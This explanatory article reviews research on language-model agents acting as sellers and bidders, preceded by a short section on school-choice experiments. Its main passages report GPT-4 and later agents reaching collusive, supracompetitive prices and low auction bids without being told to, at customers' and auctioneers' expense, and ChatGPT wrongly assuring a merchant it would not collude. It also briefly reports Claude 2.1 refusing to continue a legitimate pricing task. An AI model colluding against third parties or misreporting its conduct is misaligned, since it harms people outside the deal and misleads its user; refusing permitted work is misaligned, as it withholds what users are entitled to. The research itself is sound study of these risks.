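Students and online volunteers playing for modest sums may not behave like parents choosing a school. Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026), in *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, tested part of this by comparing 324 parents with 216 students. Participants competed in groups of 18 for places at seven imaginary schools, and parents could earn £55 for getting their first choice. Under deferred acceptance, only 26% of parents and 22% of students ranked honestly, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But students made obvious mistakes more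 often, such as not ranking their favourite school first when they were certain to get in.

This suggests that using students does not greatly distort the overall rate of honesty, although £55 is far less than what is at stake in a real school choice. The rate depends heavily on the experiment's design. Freer and colleagues cite earlier experiments where it ranged from 16% to over 90%, so differences between treatments within one experiment are more informative than any single rate.

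In the experiment with parents, 88% of participants passed quizzes on how the mechanisms worked, so Freer and colleagues doubt that gross misunderstanding explains the dishonest rankings. But the earlier experiment found that people can know how deferred acceptance works without realising that it is safe to rank schools honestly, and the same may be true of many of these parents. Misreporting under deferred acceptance rarely changed which school they got.

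## Experiments with language models as sellers and bidders

The participants in those experiments ranked schools themselves, but Gonczarowski also studies markets where people leave such decisions to an LLM agent. An LLM agent is a large language model that receives a goal, data and notes from earlier rounds, and then acts for a user.

### How the work began

He does this work mainly with Sara Fish, who was a graduate student at Harvard when the work began, and Ran Shorrer, an economist at Penn State who had written with him before. In their paper on collusion, Fish and colleagues thank the organisers of a 2023 National Bureau of Economic Research meeting on market design for creating an environment that "inspired this research".

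In the same year, they were experimenting with GPT-4, which was OpenAI's newest model at the time. In slides for an April 2025 talk, Fish and colleagues show two early failures. In one, the model gave the letter C as its price. In the other, it stopped in the middle of its notes and invented an error message.

In the slides, the three researchers also explain why they chose to study language models. Economists already knew that Q-learning, a simpler algorithm that learns by trial and error, can end up charging high prices when competing with a copy of itself. But Q-learning needs a long training period and competitors can exploit it, so many doubted that this would happen in real markets. A language model comes already trained, and a shopkeeper can instruct it in plain words. The researchers collected their main data in December 2023 and January 2024 and were still adding to the paper in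 2026.

### The market

Two sellers offer similar products that each cost 1 to make. In every round both set a price, and a formula from earlier work on Q-learning determines how much each sells. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, the first seller sells

q₁ = 100 × w₁ / (w₁ + w₂ + 1), where w₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) and w₂ = e^(4(2 − p₂)).

The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither seller.

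The Bertrand–Nash price, at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round, is 1.47 and earns each seller 22.29 per round. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92 and earn 33.75 per round from each. Economists call any price above the Bertrand–Nash price supracompetitive.

At a price of 1.92, each seller sells about 37 units. If one cuts its price to 1.70, it sells 58 units and earns about 41, while its rival's profit falls to 22. If the rival then matches the cut, both earn about 30, less than they earned at 1.92. Undercutting therefore raises a seller's profit only until the rival responds, and the expectation of a response can keep prices high without any agreement. Autonomous algorithmic collusion occurs when algorithms reach supracompetitive outcomes that nobody designed or told them to reach.

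### What each agent sees

A run lasts 300 rounds. In each round, GPT-4 receives the following for each seller:

- instructions to maximise the user's long-run profit
- the unit cost, and a price that no customer would exceed
- both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, with the agent's own sales and profits
- the plans and insights that the agent wrote in the previous round

The agent then writes new plans and insights and chooses a price. It isn't given the demand formula or told that its competitor is also a language model. The two agents can communicate only through their prices.

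Fish and colleagues first tested five models as the only seller in a market. GPT-4 found the best price in all three of its runs, and the other models never found it. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, in one case because its advice might help to manipulate prices. In a further test, GPT-4 found the best price in all 12 runs with its notes but in only 6 of 12 without them.

In the experiments with two sellers, the researchers compared two prompts, P1 and P2. In both, they told the agent to explore many pricing strategies. In P1, they added that the agent should not do anything that undermines profitability. In P2, they suggested trying risky or aggressive options and pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. They did 21 runs with each prompt, and both sellers in a run used the same one.

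### Prices and profits

Both prompts led to supracompetitive prices and profits. Over the last 50 rounds, the average price under P2 was 1.69, about halfway between the Bertrand–Nash and monopoly prices, and the average profit was 28.6. Prices under P1 were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level.

When the researchers asked agents with either prompt whether pricing below the competitor would typically increase sales, the agents answered yes every time. P2's remark about undercutting therefore gave its agents no information that the others lacked. Its wording seems to have changed how they used information they already had.

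Prices also remained supracompetitive when demand varied randomly and when one seller had a better product. In another test, the researchers modified P2 to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. In theory this should make undercutting more attractive, because the gain comes before the retaliation. But the average price hardly changed, at 1.685, and the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars as under P2. The researchers speculate that telling the model to care less about the future may have led it to consider the future more.

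In February 2026 they repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model.

| | Bertrand–Nash | GPT-5.2 average | Monopoly | Distance from Bertrand–Nash to monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.47 | 1.79 | 1.92 | 71% |
| Profit per seller | 22.29 | 27.19 | 33.75 | 43% |

Fish and colleagues describe both averages as "about halfway". That description fits the medians better, since they lie 56% of the way for price and 60% for profit. A few runs probably ended with prices so high that sales suffered, which would raise the average price and lower the average profit.

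### Rewriting an agent's plans

The agents' plans suggest one reason why prices stayed high. Of the 88,419 sentences in the plans from the main experiment, 239 mention a price war, and 221 of these are closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. But a model's stated reasons may not be what determines its actions. Fish and colleagues therefore introduced a test that they call implantation:

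1. Choose three sentences from the agents' own plans that advise against starting a price war.
2. Reset each of the 42 runs to the start of an early round, from round 2 to round 13.
3. Replace one agent's plans with one of the sentences, erase its insights in case they contradict it, and let the agent set a price.
4. Compare this price with the one the agent originally set in that round.

With two agents per run, this gives 3 × 42 × 12 × 2 = 3,024 observations. On average, the implanted sentences raised prices by 0.039. Fish and colleagues put this at about 5% of the monopoly markup, but it is closer to 4% of the 0.92 markup. The increase was 0.058 under P2 and 0.020 under P1, perhaps because P1 agents were already inclined to avoid price wars.

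The researchers also implanted four sentences that recommended undercutting, again with the insights erased, and prices fell by 0.038. Erasing the insights could itself have affected prices, but it can't explain changes in both directions, so the content of the plans must influence prices. The effect of one sentence in one round is small compared with the gap of 0.22 between P2's average price and the Bertrand–Nash price, so concern about price wars is probably only part of the explanation, as Fish and colleagues say.

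They also measured how agents responded to each other's prices. When a competitor's price had been 0.10 lower in the previous round, a P1 agent's price was about 0.01 lower on average, and a P2 agent's about 0.002 lower. Agents also tended to stay near their own previous price, so these responses lasted for several rounds. This pattern is consistent with punishing price cuts, but such a small average response would hardly make undercutting unprofitable. Perhaps the agents avoided undercutting because they expected worse retaliation than they would have faced, or perhaps a few responses were much sharper than the average.

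### Bidding in auctions

In March 2024 the researchers ran a similar experiment with auctions where the winner pays their own bid. Two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both. If they competed fully, each would bid the item's whole value and neither would profit.

One prompt reminded the agents that lower bids mean lower payments and higher profits when they win. The other reminded them that higher bids are more likely to win. In 12 runs with each prompt, agents given the first often bid well below the item's value and each earned an average of 11.5% of that value per round. Agents given the second bid close to the full value and earned 0.6%. Both reminders are true and sound harmless, but only the first produced collusive outcomes, which came at the auctioneer's expense.

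### EconEvals

The collusion paper tests a few models in detail. In 2025 Fish, Gonczarowski, Shorrer and two other Harvard researchers, Julia Shephard and Minkai Li, developed a broader set of tests. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version of these tests.

Some are benchmarks, which measure how well an agent can learn about an unfamiliar market by trial and error. The agent has 100 rounds to find the best purchases within a budget, set the most profitable prices as demand changes, or assign workers to tasks. The assignment task is a stable matching problem in which the agent does not know anyone's preferences, but learns of one or more unstable pairs after each proposal. On the hardest version, with 50 workers and 50 tasks, GPT-5 scored 90.5 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 3.2. A simple rule that goes back to Donald Knuth scored 76. It repeatedly picks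 an unstable pair at random and matches them. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored higher than this rule.

The others are litmus tests, which measure how a model balances goals when there is no single correct answer. They cover patience versus impatience, efficiency versus equality, and collusiveness versus competitiveness. Each also measures how consistently the model chooses and whether it can handle a version of the task with one clear goal, so that incompetence is not mistaken for a preference.

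The collusiveness test uses the same two-seller market. A score of 0 means prices at or below the Bertrand–Nash price, and 1 means prices at or above the monopoly price.

| Model | Collusiveness | Runs in which it found the best price as the only seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.32 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5 | 0.04 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.42 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.14 | 3 of 3 |
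| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 2 of 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 | 0 of 3 |

Each company's newer models scored lower, and GPT-5 competed almost fully. But a few months later, in the other experiment, GPT-5.2 charged prices clearly above the competitive level, so it is too early to conclude that collusion disappears as models improve. That experiment used a higher reasoning setting and a differently built agent, so how a company sets up its agent may matter as much as which model it uses.

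### When sellers use different agents

In most of these experiments, both sellers use the same model with the same instructions. Real competitors may use different models or instructions, which may make it harder for their agents to settle on a high price.

Fish and colleagues tested a mild version of this by giving one GPT-4 seller P1 and the other P2. Both still charged supracompetitive prices, but the P1 seller charged less than it did against another P1 seller, and the P2 seller undercut it and earned more. A merchant using P1 would therefore have a reason to switch to something like P2. That would help customers somewhat, but prices are supracompetitive even when both sellers use P2.

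Greater differences between agents can weaken collusion further. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) experimented with open-source models and found that similar agents charged 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when the agents differed in patience and to 7% when they had access to different data. Adding more language models broke up the collusion, as did setting language models against Q-learning algorithms. Differences in model size did not break it up, because one agent led on price and the other followed.

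However, using models from different companies may not be enough. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in a similar market, using the cheapest models from four providers and a shortened form of P1. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit available from collusion, Gemini sellers 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24%. GPT sellers captured none, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly level.

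Taken together, Lee's mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than the uniform ones, and only the market with one seller from each provider was significantly less collusive on its own. Markets that included Gemini tended to be more collusive than uniform markets of the same models, because Gemini started with the highest prices and the other models priced just below it. Gemini then earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, much as the P1 agent earned less than the P2 agent.

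So the objection is partly right. Collusion is weaker when sellers differ in patience or information, or when there are many of them, but mixing brands of model does little by itself to protect customers. Lee's agents all had the same instructions and saw the same price history, which may be why mixing brands made less difference than it did in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues.

### Limits of the simulated market

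The main experiments have two sellers, a fixed demand formula, constant costs and a single time horizon. No new competitor enters, and no owner rewrites the instructions after seeing the results. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that the market leaves out many real-world complexities. Their results show that language models can collude autonomously, but not how common this is or how much it costs customers.

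Lee cites research on older pricing software at German petrol stations, where margins rose after both stations in a local duopoly adopted it, but not when only one did.

High prices may also have a less strategic explanation. Lee notes that critics of the Q-learning experiments attribute some apparently collusive prices to algorithms that had not explored enough alternatives. P1 agents may also have explored too little. They sometimes priced above the monopoly level, which no successful cartel would want, and their plans were more often about keeping prices within a profitable range, while P2 agents wrote more about exploring and undercutting. But GPT-4 explored well enough to find the best price when it was the only seller, and the implantation test shows that concern about price wars raises prices. Both explanations may be partly true. Customers pay the same either way, but a regulator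 trying to fix the problem would need to know which matters more.

### Alignment and regulation

In June 2025, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer published the essay *Navigating the Space Between Collision and Collusion* in TechREG Chronicle. They distinguish between aligning each AI agent with its own user's goals and aligning the whole system of interacting agents with society's goals. Agents need to coordinate to work together well, but in some settings coordination does harm. In the pricing experiments, for example, the agents made good profits for their users while customers paid more. Aligning each agent more closely with its user's goals would not solve this problem.

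Fish and colleagues have become more cautious in public about regulation. In the abstract of the March 2024 version of the collusion paper, they wrote that the findings "underscore the need for antitrust regulation regarding algorithmic pricing". The introduction to the 2026 version refers instead to "unique challenges to any future regulation", which leaves open whether new regulation is needed. The announcement of an April 2025 talk on the work had already used that phrase.

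One challenge is that American law mainly forbids agreements to fix prices, and these agents make none. Banning algorithms that threaten retaliation may not be enough either. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* describes a proof by Natalie Collina, Aaron Roth and others that prices can stay high even when one seller's algorithm ignores everything its rival does, and so can't threaten to retaliate. Jason Hartline, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, would instead permit only a class of algorithms that reach competitive prices when they face each other. He and his colleagues have a way to check whether an algorithm belongs to this class without seeing its code, which could help with language models because their workings are hard to interpret.

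Fish and colleagues point out that merchants may not know what their agents are doing. When they asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead a seller to collude, its answer was no, on the grounds that price-fixing is illegal and unethical. A merchant could reasonably trust this answer and still end up charging collusive prices. They suggest that enforcement could even backfire if future models learn collusive pricing from published antitrust cases or from papers like theirs.
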